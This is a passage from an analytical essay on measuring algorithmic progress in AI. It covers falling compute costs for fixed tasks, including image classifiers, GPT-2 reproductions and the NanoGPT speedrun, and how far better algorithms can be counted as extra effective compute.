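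Many of the amounts are tiny by current standards. The experiments in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which costs about $80 at the October 2026 rental price. FlashAttention took 6.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or $1,200. A quarter of the innovations needed hardly any computation, because they do the same calculation more efficiently and a short test can show that the answer is unchanged. Some of those still required a lot of hardware. For example, ZeRO, a way of dividing a large model among many chips, was developed on equipment as fast as about 50 H100s.

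Barnett studied whether governments could slow algorithmic progress by limiting access to compute. About half of the innovations in the study would still have been possible if no experiment could have used more computation than the training of GPT-2, a 2019 language model. The share is about the same with a limit of eight H100s, which cost roughly $16,000 a month to rent, so researchers with modest hardware could apparently have found many of the ideas in recent models.

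But his totals omit failed experiments, early explorations that never reached a paper, and the earlier work each innovation built on. Many innovations also needed larger tests later, before anyone trusted them at full scale. The totals are therefore less than the compute the researchers used. The discoveries might still have required less than these totals, because people with less compute might have used it more efficiently. Counting innovations also treats them all as equally valuable. If the half that needed big computers produced most of the savings, a team without them would have fallen much further behind than the count implies.

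The amount of computation is rising as well. Among innovations that needed a significant amount, it grew about 2.5-fold a year, while Barnett estimates that the computation a dollar buys grew about 1.3-fold. The computing cost of a typical innovation has therefore almost doubled each year. Perhaps the easy ideas are running out. Researchers may also just be using the larger machines they now have, which Barnett thinks explains at least part of the increase.

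Cheaper chips thus lower D first by making methods cheaper to run and later by helping people find new ones. One can still divide a past fall in D into a part from prices and a part from knowledge, but the part from knowledge would have been smaller if prices had not fallen. For the same reason, anyone estimating D(T, 2020, E) has to specify how much compute the hypothetical researchers get, since five years of research with 2020's computers is very different from five years with the Compute Fairy's.

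The amount of compute also affects which ideas people look for. Barnett expects researchers under a tight limit to run smaller experiments, drop unpromising ones sooner, and turn towards methods that suit small models. Abundant compute would have the opposite effect. With a trillion times more compute and memory bandwidth, hardly anybody would have bothered to invent FlashAttention. In a reply to Kokotajlo, one reader suggested that they might have explored meta-learning instead, where researchers train a system to learn better. Calculating exactly how one level of learning affects the other takes so much compute that most methods approximate it or leave it out, but abundant compute might make the exact version worthwhile. The methods of 2020 were those that had been useful to people who were short of compute, so an estimate of 10³⁵ FLOP based on those methods probably overstates what people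 used to runs of that size would need.

### When AI does the research

A researcher-year was never an exact unit, but it is getting harder to interpret because AI now does part of the work. If AI takes over some of a researcher's tasks, a year of that person's time produces more research, especially in the kinds of work that AI does well. "Five years of work by a hundred people" is therefore a larger allowance if the five years begin in 2026 rather than in 2020.

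Some spending on research labour also becomes spending on compute. Barnett's figures count only the compute used in experiments, so a similar survey of discoveries made in 2026 would also have to count the compute used to come up with them.

AI supplied nearly all of the labour for Anthropic's 3-SAT algorithm, whose core took 14 million tokens, or about ten million words. At one word a second, slightly below what Cotra considers a good typing speed, a person would need about 2,800 hours, or 1.4 working years, to type that much. But a mathematician wouldn't write down ten million words on the way to a proof, and might have found the idea in a month or never, so the discovery shouldn't be counted as 1.4 researcher-years. It makes more sense to record the tokens or dollars used per attempt and divide by the success rate. At an assumed price of $50 per million tokens, one attempt of that length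 costs $700, and if one attempt in ten succeeds, a discovery costs $7,000 on average.

Once research has a price like this, E = 0 becomes harder to distinguish from a positive E. "Run the AI until it finds a procedure for T, then run the procedure" is a method that anybody with access to the AI can carry out without making a discovery. Levin's universal search also fits that description, but it requires far too much computation to be practical, while the AI's search may be practical. One can count the AI's research among the resources the method uses and reserve E for research by people. D(T, t, 0) then becomes finite for some tasks that nobody has studied, and it falls for many tasks at once whenever a better AI researcher comes out.

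Like any unreliable method, this one works only if somebody can check the result, which is hard to do for transformative AI. A program can test a new model on a set of problems in an afternoon, but Cotra's threshold is a tenfold increase in the rate of economic growth, and finding out whether a model had met it would take years.

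## How fast the cost of fixed tasks has fallen

Records show how much research has lowered the cost of tasks that people had already done, but nobody can observe how much more research would lower the cost of an untried task. To measure a past fall, a researcher fixes the task and its success threshold, lists the methods that reach the threshold with their dates and costs, and keeps only those that cost less than every earlier method. The costs of these methods over time give D(T, t), and a straight line fitted to the logarithms of those costs gives the trend. If the cost falls by a factor of F in Y years, it falls by a factor of F^(1/Y) each year and halves every Y ÷ log₂ F years.

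Because D falls in steps, the measured rate depends on when the record starts and ends. In the invented sound archive example, the compute needed falls from 400 units in Year 0 to 40 in Year 8, a halving every 2.4 years. A measurement in Year 7, just before the discovery of method C, would have shown only a fourfold fall, or a halving every 3.5 years.

### Textbook problems

In 2010 a council of scientists advising the US President wrote that in many areas better algorithms had improved performance far more than faster processors had. Its evidence was a single example, programs for solving systems of linear equations. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) checked the claim on a much wider sample. They collected the problems that the writers of 57 textbooks considered important enough to discuss, and traced the algorithms for each through more than 1,100 research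 papers. This gave them 113 "families", each containing algorithms that give exact solutions to the same problem. Sorting by comparison is one family, and mergesort is one of its 18 members.

Sherry and Thompson counted an algorithm as an improvement only if its number of steps grew more slowly with input size on the worst inputs. They converted the growth rates into numbers of steps for three input sizes, ignoring constant factors, and expressed each algorithm family's gain as an average yearly rate. They compared these rates with the growth in processor speed between 1978 and 2017 on SPECint, a standard test.

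| Items in the input | Median family's gain per year | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| One thousand | 6% | 18% |
| One million | 15% | 30% |
| One billion | 28% | 43% |

In the median algorithm family, algorithms improved faster than hardware only for problems of about a trillion items or more. But few families resemble the median. Just under half hardly improved at any problem size, in some cases because the known algorithm was already the best possible. Another 14 per cent improved by more than 1,000 per cent a year, typically because a polynomial-time algorithm replaced an exponential-time one.

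One such family builds optimal binary search trees, which arrange items so that the average lookup is as short as possible. The obvious method takes exponential time. In 1971 Donald Knuth published a method that takes about n³ steps, and Hu and Tucker published one that takes about n log n. For a thousand items, that reduced the work from a billion steps to roughly ten thousand. A yearly rate means little here, because both improvements came in the same year and the size of the gain mostly reflects how slow the exponential method was, which nobody would have run on a thousand items.

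Ignoring constant factors could have inflated the results. Sherry and Thompson therefore reconstructed the actual number of steps for the first and last algorithms in 65 per cent of the families, and found nearly the same gains. The results may be more inflated for the families they couldn't reconstruct. In matrix multiplication, for example, the algorithms with the best growth rates are faster only on inputs too large to occur in practice.

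The survey also leaves out approximate methods and progress that doesn't improve worst-case performance, such as advances in CDCL solvers. So the figures describe one kind of progress over a fair sample of problems, and the computation a practitioner needs may have fallen much faster or not at all.

### Integer programming, chess and Go

Mixed-integer programming shows how large the omitted kind of progress can be. The task is to find the best plan when some of the quantities must be whole numbers, such as how many lorries to send to each depot. It is NP-hard, but commercial solvers have become much faster on the problems that customers have. Hernandez and Brown describe a benchmark of 1,892 such problems, on which successive releases of two commercial solvers became 500,000 times faster over about 20 years with the hardware held fixed, doubling in speed every 13 months. Hardware became about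 1,500 times faster over the same period, so the two gains together would reduce a 24-year job to one second.

Robert Bixby, who designed the benchmark and did the analysis, ran the company that sells one of the solvers, so he had a reason to show large gains. However, the time limit understated the gains. Each attempt was stopped after 30,000 seconds, about eight hours, and counted as 30,000 seconds even if the old solver would have needed a year, which made the early releases look better than they were. Hernandez and Brown knew of no related field with faster measured progress over those years, so it would be a mistake to treat this rate of progress as typical.

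Progress in games is harder to express as a fall in cost, because the records track how strong programs became rather than the cost of reaching a fixed strength. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) found that chess programs gained about 50 Elo rating points a year over four decades. A player with a 50-point advantage has an expected score of about 57 per cent. Go programs gained about one stone (a unit of handicap) a year over three decades. In both games, roughly half of the gain came from faster hardware, although the chess data were very noisy.

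If every doubling of computing power adds the same number of Elo points, an even split means that better chess programs cut the computation needed for a fixed rating about as fast as chips sped up. This conversion is less reliable in Go, where Grace found that each doubling added fewer points than the last. Across her six fields, which also included physics simulations and factoring, the gains from algorithms were 50 to 100 per cent as large as those from hardware.

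### Image classifiers from 2012 to 2019

Hernandez and Brown applied the same method to machine learning, with AlexNet's accuracy as the threshold. They retrained most of the important image classifiers of the period, using public code and its suggested settings, and counted the computation each network needed to match AlexNet. To get this count, they multiplied the FLOP per image by the number of images in one pass through the data and by the number of passes.

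The computation needed to train a network to AlexNet's accuracy fell 44-fold over seven years, halving about every 16 months. Moore's law, the old rule that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, would have given an 11-fold fall over the same period. Most of the reduction came from needing fewer passes through the training images. EfficientNet-b0, the last record-holder, needed 22 times fewer passes than AlexNet and half as much arithmetic per pass. GoogLeNet, the first to improve on AlexNet's training computation, needed 11 times fewer passes but about 2.6 times more arithmetic per pass, so a comparison of arithmetic per image alone would have shown it as less efficient than AlexNet.

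The result also depends on how much effort goes into tuning the training settings. The suggested settings cut the size of the parameter changes tenfold after 30 passes, and many of the networks reached AlexNet's accuracy on the 31st. When Hernandez and Brown shrank the changes smoothly instead, the networks often reached it with a half or a quarter of the computation. Better tuning for this threshold could only have lowered the later figures further.

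Reaching a higher accuracy on the same photographs took half as much compute every 17 months, which suggests that the rate does not depend heavily on the accuracy threshold. In machine translation, the compute needed fell 61-fold in three years, halving every six months. Hernandez and Brown also list faster falls for programs that play Go and the computer game Dota, but each covers a year or less of one laboratory's work on its own program.

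### The price of a test score

For language models, the easiest cost to observe is what users pay. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, collected the lowest advertised price per token for each model at different dates from April 2024 to late 2025. They multiplied it by the number of tokens the model used on a benchmark, such as GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. This gives the price of sitting the whole test. They then fitted the equation

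log(price) = a + b × log(s ÷ (1 − s)) + c × t

where s is the score as a fraction of full marks and t is the date. The middle term allows for better scores costing more, and stretches the scale near 100 per cent, where each extra point is harder to get. The number c is then the yearly change in the logarithm of the price at a fixed score.

Among models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score, the price of reaching a given score fell five- to tenfold a year. Earlier work had found falls of 10- to 1,000-fold, partly because it compared prices per token, which leaves out the extra tokens that newer models often use to reason before answering. If a newer model costs a tenth as much per token but writes five times as many tokens, running the test costs half as much.

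These prices reflect both sellers' profits and the falling cost of chips. To remove the effect of profits, Gundlach and colleagues looked at models whose parameters anyone can download, since companies that host the same model compete and can't charge much above cost. To remove the effect of cheaper chips, they divided by the fall in hardware prices. The remaining decline was about threefold a year, which they attribute to better algorithms. Byrnes accepts this figure but thinks most of the decline comes from distilling ever better large models into small ones.

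The rate of decline varied widely around this average. Prices fell 31-fold a year among the models with the highest scores on the science questions, but only 1.7-fold among those with the lowest. For SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, there were only 21 data points, too few to rule out no progress. Even so, the cost of testing a typical new model stayed flat or rose, because the new models were larger and reasoned for longer.

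### Matching last year's model with less training

Falls in training compute are harder to measure, because many companies don't publish how much they use. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) combines Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each of several score thresholds, Scher fitted a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached the threshold with less training compute than any earlier model. This measures what Scher calls catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to reach a level of ability after the first model reaches it.

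The median threshold gave a 16-fold fall per year. An average weighted towards the thresholds Scher trusted most gave a 57-fold fall, equivalent to a halving every two months. Scher's overall estimate was 20-fold per year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true rate was between 2-fold and 200-fold.

That interval is so wide because the estimates for individual thresholds differ greatly. The compute needed to reach an index score of 50 fell about twofold a year, while the compute needed to reach 45 fell 30,000-fold a year. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model to reach 45, and about a week later Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached it with far less estimated compute. The 30,000-fold figure reflects the order in which two companies with different methods released their models and, as Scher says, not a leap in methods that week. In an even more extreme example from Epoch AI, GPT-5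 came out a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold fall in one month, extrapolated to a year, is 5¹², or about 244 million-fold.

Errors in the compute figures also bias the estimate. Since the method keeps only the model that uses the least compute at each date, a model whose compute has been badly underestimated is likely to be selected. An early version of Scher's analysis gave a rate of about 200-fold a year because of a couple of such mistakes.

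One reader of the post objected that the result depended on Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which had used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Scher removed both and still got 44-fold by the weighted average and 16-fold by the median, and the reader withdrew the objection. Two other objections have held up better. Developers increasingly tune models to score well on popular benchmarks, and over time the test questions leak into the training data (contamination). Both make later models look better than they are, so the compute needed for a given ability seems to fall faster than it does.

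The other objection is that later models are more likely to be trained to reason at length, which moves part of the computation from training to use. In Scher's own check, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B outscored its Qwen2.5-72B after about seven and a half months, with roughly a tenth of the training compute. But it costs more to run, because the price per token is similar and its answers are much longer. With enough questions, the newer model is therefore the more expensive way to reach the old score. Scher considers this a minor problem when the worry is misuse, since one study put the cost of having a model develop a working cyberattack at about $24. For ordinary commercial work, the objection is stronger than Scher's reply, because running costs decide whether people use a model at all.

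Scher and the reader nevertheless made similar forecasts. Both started from a DeepSeek model of September 2025 trained with 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher expected the training compute needed to match it to fall 20-fold over the following year, and the reader expected it to fall about 13-fold. They disagreed mainly about how much of such a fall counts as algorithmic progress.

Estimates from 2026 still differ. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the yearly fall at two- to sixfold. In a February review of the published figures, Epoch AI's Anson Ho guessed tenfold, including post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and reason. A widely cited 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues was threefold, but it covered only the main training stage and the years from 2012 to 2023. The last column below shows how long it would take at each rate for the cost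 of a $1 billion training run to fall to $1 million without cheaper chips.

| Estimate | Fall per year | Range | Time for a 1,000-fold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 | 6.3 years (1.7 to 17) |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | not given | 2 to 6 | 3.9 to 10 years |
| Epoch AI's review | 10-fold | 2 to 50 | 3 years (1.8 to 10) |
| Scher | 20-fold | 2 to 200 | 2.3 years (1.3 to 10) |

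In its review, Epoch AI doubts that any particular estimate should be trusted. The estimates are based on few models and assume that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. If developers with unusually large or small budgets tend to have better methods, the trend line mixes the effect of methods with the effect of budgets. Ho concedes that in one of his own papers this could have made progress look up to nine times faster than it was.

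In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) simulated whether AI that does AI research could keep accelerating its own progress without more chips. This never happened in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency gains, but it happened in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest. The speed of efficiency gains affected the outcome more than any other input, and existing estimates disagreed about it most.

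### GPT-2 for $73

For GPT-2, both ends of the calculation are public. Willison (2026) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who says that in 2019 OpenAI used 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for 168 hours at $8 an hour each:

32 × 168 × $8 = $43,008

In January 2026, Karpathy's program nanochat trained a model that at least matched GPT-2's score of 0.2565 on CORE, which combines 22 tests of knowledge and reasoning. Training took 3.04 hours on eight H100s and cost about $73. The cost of reaching that score had fallen by a factor of 589 in seven years, halving about every nine months, or falling about 2.5-fold each year.

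The record was beaten within a week. The best time on the nanochat leaderboard was down to 2.91 hours on 2 February and 2.76 on 5 February. RepoPilot, a site that summarises software projects, lists a time of 1.65 hours on 14 March, after a change of training data and some "autoresearch", in which an AI agent runs the experiments. At the same hourly price, that run costs about $40. On that figure, the cost has fallen nearly 1,100-fold since 2019, halving about every eight and a half months.

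In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes divides the original 600-fold fall into four parts:

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (better learning algorithms) × 2.5 (optimisation for the hardware) × 8 (better data) = 600

He offers this as a guess that fits his general view, and says he did not check it in detail. On his figures, everything except hardware reduced the cost by a factor of 100, so at fixed chip prices the cost would have halved about every 13 months. Data made the largest single contribution. GPT-2 learned from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, while nanochat's January version learned from a much more carefully filtered collection of educational pages.

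Hans Gundlach, who led *The Price of Progress*, divides the fall in cost differently for an earlier milestone, Karpathy's 2024 copy of GPT-2, which cost $672. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* (Gundlach, 2026) starts from $50,000 and attributes a factor of 10 to hardware and a factor of 3 to using fewer FLOP, thanks to better data and to not showing the model the same text many times. That leaves a little more than a factor of 2 for making fuller use of the chips. Gundlach warns that some inputs could be wrong by a factor of four, which would be enough to eliminate that last factor.

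His hardware factor may well be too high. He assumes an H100 performs 1.98 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, twice the peak speed Epoch AI uses. With Epoch AI's figure, the factor is about 5.5, close to Byrnes's 6, and the unexplained remainder doubles. We know the total fall in the cost of GPT-2 quite well, but how we divide it among causes depends on choices like this one.

D(T, 2019) was also probably lower than $43,000, which is what one particular method cost. OpenAI wasn't trying to reach a certain CORE score as cheaply as possible, and CORE did not exist yet. Gundlach thinks the company could have trained GPT-2 much more efficiently with a larger dataset of the same quality.

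### Young tasks and old ones

The computing time a task needs often falls fastest just after people start working on it. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small version of GPT-2 (about 124 million parameters) as quickly as possible to a fixed prediction error on a fixed set of web pages. Everyone uses eight H100s, so the hardware stays constant. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI, reports that 36 contributors set 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, cutting the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a factor of 31.

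Most of that fall came early. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* puts the record at three minutes by January 2025, a 15-fold fall in about eight months, or a halving every two months. The record then stayed near three minutes until July. From January 2025 to March 2026, it fell by only a further factor of 2.1, or a halving every 13 months.

METR's classification of the records explains much of this. Ideas that contributors took directly from papers or software libraries gave a factor of 6.7, ideas they adapted gave 3.0, and ideas they invented gave 1.6. Apart from one important invention, a training method called Muon, contributors set the first 20 records mostly by applying what researchers elsewhere already knew. Many of the borrowed tools existed before the contest, though some came out during it. The 45-minute program was therefore well above D(T, t) from the start,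 and part of the early "progress" was people combining known methods.

The same 31-fold gain can look fast or slow, depending on the starting date. Over the 22 months of the contest, it comes to about 6.5-fold a year. Gundlach treats the contest as a stand-in for all the progress since GPT-2 appeared in 2019, and gets 1.6-fold a year. The contest holds the data fixed, and when he adds a rough allowance for better data, the figure rises to about 2.2-fold. Small models may also be a poor guide to large ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues could account for less than a hundredfold gain in models of this size, out of an estimated 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023.

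In July, METR (2026) estimated that a 1 per cent improvement took about 16 hours of skilled labour, worth roughly $2,500, and that the effort per successful contribution had stayed about the same since January 2025. METR found this stability surprising, and one might expect the effort to rise as the easy improvements run out. The estimate is rough, since it relies on interviews with two contributors and on a language model's judgement of the rest. At that price, halving the training time again would take 69 improvements of 1 per cent and about $170,000 of labour. It would save 26 cents per training run at the October 2026 rental price. Nobody would pay for this just to train small copies of GPT-2 more cheaply. The contest has continued because people enjoy it and because some of the ideas, like Muon, turned out to be useful for large models.

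### Tasks that people try to make cheaper

A task's rate of progress depends as much on the attention it receives as on its age. Researchers publish figures for tasks on which they have made progress, and measuring a task leads them to make progress on it. Grace found a clear sign of the first effect, selective publication, in Boolean satisfiability, the family of problems that includes 3-SAT. In competitions planned in advance, solvers improved by 5 to 15 per cent a year. Surveys that chose their problems afterwards found much faster progress. She therefore suggests treating many published rates as optimistic.

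She also expects qualities that are easy to measure to improve faster than vaguer ones. Speech recognition is easier to test in a quiet room than across the range of places where people use it, so developers improve its performance in quiet rooms, though users may care about the wider range. The index that Scher used has a similar bias because it includes tests of using software tools, which hardly any developer trained models to do in 2023. A 2023 model may score badly on the index for lack of that training, and the next model can catch up very cheaply.

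The NanoGPT contest rewards task-specific tricks more than most benchmarks do. Its founder, Keller Jordan, has said that some of the winning tricks probably won't work on larger models. These tricks lower the cost of the contest's task, so they count fully towards its D, but they are little evidence that the cost of other tasks has fallen.

### Catching up and getting there first

All the rates so far describe how quickly the compute needed for a known achievement falls, because the method requires somebody to have already reached the threshold. These rates are suited to predicting when a second company, or a thousandth, will be able to afford the same achievement. *The Closing Window* (2026) uses them this way. If governments try to control dangerous models by monitoring large clusters of chips, a falling compute requirement means that they must keep monitoring smaller clusters, until perhaps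 a single consumer chip is enough. The paper cites estimates from threefold to 60-fold a year, which leave governments very different amounts of time.

A forecast about an untried task needs frontier progress instead, meaning how far improved methods reduce the compute needed to reach a level that nobody has reached before. Measuring this requires knowing how much compute the old methods would have needed to reach the new level, and usually nobody has run that experiment. The 44-fold fall is measured from AlexNet, which was more accurate than any earlier system, so it leaves out AlexNet's own contribution. Hernandez and Brown think that a scaled-up version of DQN, a 2013 program that learned to play video games, could easily have needed 1,000 times more compute than AlphaGo to play Go as well. Tables of falling compute requirements for Go also leave out this reduction, because they start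 with AlphaGo.

They conclude that efficiency often improves faster before a capability first appears than after it. There are also good reasons to expect the opposite, since people who come second know that the task is possible and often know roughly how the first solution works. They can also train on the first model's outputs, which nobody at the frontier can do. The relative strength of these arguments probably varies from task to task, so there is no standard factor for converting the rate before a capability appears into the rate after.

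Cotra assumed a halving time of two to three years, longer than the 16 months that Hernandez and Brown had measured. According to Epoch AI, one reason was that researchers can work directly on benchmarks but would not be able to do so on transformative AI. Most rates measured since then have been faster, and Epoch AI cites the writer Scott Alexander's argument that her slow rate may have put her median date for transformative AI, around 2050, more than a decade too late. The newer rates suggest that her assumption was too cautious, but they come from benchmarks and from models catching up with earlier ones, so they can't show how much faster her rate should have been.

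## Whether better algorithms can be counted as extra compute

Forecasters often treat better methods as if they were extra compute. If today's methods need a tenth of the FLOP that the methods of some base year needed, a project with 10²⁵ FLOP can do what would have taken 10²⁶ FLOP in the base year. The larger figure is the project's effective compute:

effective compute = physical compute × gain in efficiency since the base year

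Counting better algorithms as extra compute puts difficulty and resources on one scale. The forecaster estimates once how many base-year FLOP a task needs, and then only has to predict when somebody's effective compute will reach that number. Suppose a task would take 10³⁰ FLOP with the methods of 2020, and methods have become three times as efficient every year. By 2026 the gain is 3⁶, or 729. A training run with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the size of Grok 4's, then counts as 3.6 × 10²⁹ FLOP and falls short by a factor of 2.7. If methods had improved tenfold a year, the same run would count as 5 × 10³² FLOP, 500 times what the task needs.

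The calculation uses a single gain, g, for everything:

cost with the old methods = g × cost with the new methods

This holds only if g is the same for all tasks and for both small and large computations. The old methods must also be able to reach the required performance given enough compute, since otherwise the left-hand side doesn't exist. D(T, t) itself requires none of these assumptions. A forecaster makes them only when converting one year's compute into another's.

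### One gain for every task

The premise that all tasks gain equally from better algorithms is not literally true. Hernandez and Brown measured a 44-fold gain in image classification over seven years and a 61-fold gain in translation over three years. The premise is more plausible for language models, because one model does many tasks and a better training method usually helps with most of them.

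Even so, some improvements help much more with certain tasks than with others. Epoch AI estimates that the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, improved results on science and mathematics tests about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would have. The gain is presumably much smaller on questions that require recalling a fact rather than working through a series of steps.

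How fast algorithms appear to improve also depends on the measure. Anson Ho, in *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress*, notes that language models have become better at predicting text at a fairly steady pace, while the length of text they can take in grew slowly until about 2022 and then rose sharply after FlashAttention. Other changes have no obvious equivalent in extra FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of training a model to follow instructions, which makes it far more useful without reducing the compute needed to reach a given prediction error.

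### One gain at every scale

Suppose that reaching performance level s takes 10^(1.2s) FLOP with an old method and 10^s FLOP with a new one.

| Level s | Old method | New method | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP | 10,000 |
| 24 | 6.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 63,000 |
| 25 | 10³⁰ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 100,000 |

If a developer adopts the new method at level 20 and then only buys more chips, the method's advantage over the old one will grow tenfold by level 25, without any new ideas. If the developer's compute grows fourfold a year, this looks like algorithmic progress of 32 per cent a year. A forecaster who knows that level 25 would take 10³⁰ FLOP with the old method, and who has measured a 10,000-fold gain at level 20, will expect the new method to need 10²⁶ FLOP at level 25, when it actually needs 10²⁵.

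The best-known estimate of progress in language models assumes that this doesn't happen. Ho and colleagues (2024) collected hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted their prediction errors to a formula of this form:

error = floor + A ÷ (aN)^α + B ÷ (bM)^β

N is the number of parameters and M is the number of training tokens. The floor is the error that remains because text is partly unpredictable. The multipliers a and b represent better methods and grow exponentially with a model's date. Training compute is proportional to N × M, so the gain in effective compute is a × b. This gain doubled about every eight months, for a total of 22,000-fold. The exponents α and β determine how quickly extra compute reduces the error. They are the same for every design and every year, so better methods can shift the curve in this formula but can't make it steeper.

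Gundlach and colleagues tried to trace the 22,000-fold gain to specific inventions. They took a small language model, replaced one component at a time with its older equivalent, and measured the compute each version needed to reach the same prediction error. Most components made less than a twofold difference. Combining all the changes gave a 7.9-fold gain, although multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7. Published estimates for inventions they didn't test added a factor of about ten, for a total of 76, which left a factor of 290 unexplained.

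They then compared designs at a range of sizes. Before the transformer, most language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read a text one token at a time and carry forward a running summary. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to match the error a transformer reached with about 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 29 times as much to match the lower error a transformer reached with about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. On the fitted curves, each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies its advantage by about 2.4, compared with 1.6 in the invented example above.

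The other change that depends on scale is a corrected rule for dividing compute between parameters and data. Under an influential 2020 rule by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of any extra compute went to parameters. A developer with ten times as much compute would use about 5.4 times as many parameters and 1.9 times as much data. Under the 2022 "Chinchilla" rule, the developer would increase both by a factor of about 3.2. The two rules give similar results at the scale Kaplan's team tested, but they diverge at larger scales. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, following the old rule used 3.7 times as much compute as needed in 2023, and would use more than 200 times as much as needed in a run the size of Grok 4's.

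Extrapolated to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the gains multiply to

352 (LSTM to transformer) × 3.7 (better division of compute) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,360

The two changes that depend on scale account for 88 per cent of this total in logarithmic terms. A factor of 6.5 within the 22,000 is still unexplained, and might come from better data, many small inventions or errors in the extrapolation.

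Those errors could be large. The biggest network in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the estimate for 2023 extends the curves by about five orders of magnitude. If the difference in slope between the LSTM and the transformer is 25 per cent smaller or larger than measured, the total could be anything from 485 to 35,860, even if the curves still match the measurements at 10¹⁶ FLOP. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale up transformers and hardly any time on LSTMs, so better settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap. The total is therefore little more than a guess, but the finding that the gain grows with scale is firmer because the growth already appears within the measured range.

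Scale dependence can't explain everything either. Ho, writing for Epoch AI, notes that models improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data.

Distillation breaks the premise in a different way. Epoch AI explains that without a better teacher, distillation only reduces the compute needed to reproduce existing abilities. Yet if it can match a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP using a thirtieth of that compute, the definition makes 10²⁵ FLOP of distillation equivalent to 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP of ordinary training.

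### Old inventions or new ones?

If the transformer's advantage keeps growing with scale, some of the algorithmic progress measured each year may come from a 2017 invention. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes imagines that developers switched to transformers in 2018 and made no other algorithmic changes until 2025, while the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew tenfold because the models got bigger. On his reading, Ho's method would show tenfold algorithmic progress over those seven years, or 39 per cent a year, even though the algorithms had stayed the same. He guesses that real improvements to the learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the transformer and the corrected division of compute, total about tenfold.

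One reader doubted that Ho's method would go wrong in this way. The data after 2018 include models of many sizes from different years. If later models were no better than earlier ones trained with equal compute, the fit should show no progress. That is right in principle, but the reader added that compute and date rise together so closely in the data that the results are very noisy. Also, if a formula forces the same slope on LSTMs and transformers, the transformer's steeper slope could easily show up as an effect of date.

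Another reader objected that Gundlach and colleagues had tested only six of more than forty inventions. The reader listed many more from recent Chinese models, including Muon, which alone roughly halves the compute needed. A co-author replied that the paper was meant to account for Ho's estimate, which covers progress only up to mid-2023, and that most of these inventions came later. The reply answers the objection to the paper, but progress since 2023 may still have come from many small inventions. This point led Byrnes to raise his own estimate from between three- and fivefold to tenfold.

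The same reader gave an example of a large gain with no famous invention behind it. DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, matched two model families from 2023 on a test of everyday reasoning with about a tenth of their compute, and nothing in its published design obviously explained why. Byrnes suggested that the training data might explain it, since Gopher learned from about 20 times more text from books. Nobody has trained Gopher's design on the other models' data to find out whether the design or the data was responsible.

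### If ideas depend on scale

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates how much of the improvement in training efficiency would have occurred without growth in compute. Using an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' figures, it puts the gain from 2017 to 2025 at 21,400-fold with compute growing as it did, but only 155-fold with every training run held at 10¹⁸ FLOP. The time for efficiency to double rises from about 7 months to 13. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain comes from the switch to the transformer, so progress would look much slower still without it.

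Scale also affects how easily people find ideas. If an invention gives the same twofold gain at every scale, a researcher can test it with little compute, but the improvement may be hard to see when the older method has been carefully tuned. A thousandfold gain at large scale is much easier to notice. Forethought argues that if nobody had invented the transformer by 2026, even a badly built one would now beat an LSTM by a factor of perhaps 100. If so, more compute would bring more discoveries as well as larger gains from old ones.

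A change to an algorithm or its training data can also help at small scale but hurt at large scale. Forethought cites a study of data filtering, the removal of poor text from a training set, which found that filtering helps small training runs but that with enough compute it is best to keep all the text. A forecaster who measured the gain on small models and applied it to large ones would be counting a harmful change as extra compute.

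Past progress at fixed compute was slower than people thought, which suggests slower progress in future if compute stops growing. But if each scale has its own stock of useful ideas, the past is also a weaker guide, and researchers who stopped at 10³² FLOP might find many ideas that don't work at today's scale. Some measurements support the prediction of slower progress, while the existence of a large untouched stock of ideas is mostly speculation.

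The distinction matters for proposals to limit AI by capping the size of training runs. One proposal sets the cap at 10²⁴ FLOP. It also calls for restrictions on research, because it assumes that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. If much of that fall depends on growing compute, a cap would stay effective for longer without those restrictions. If governments instead let compute grow and tried only to suppress new algorithms, the algorithms would become steadily easier to discover. Forethought acknowledges that its evidence mainly concerns prediction error, and that nobody has measured how the gains from later stages of training change with scale.

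### The choice of base year

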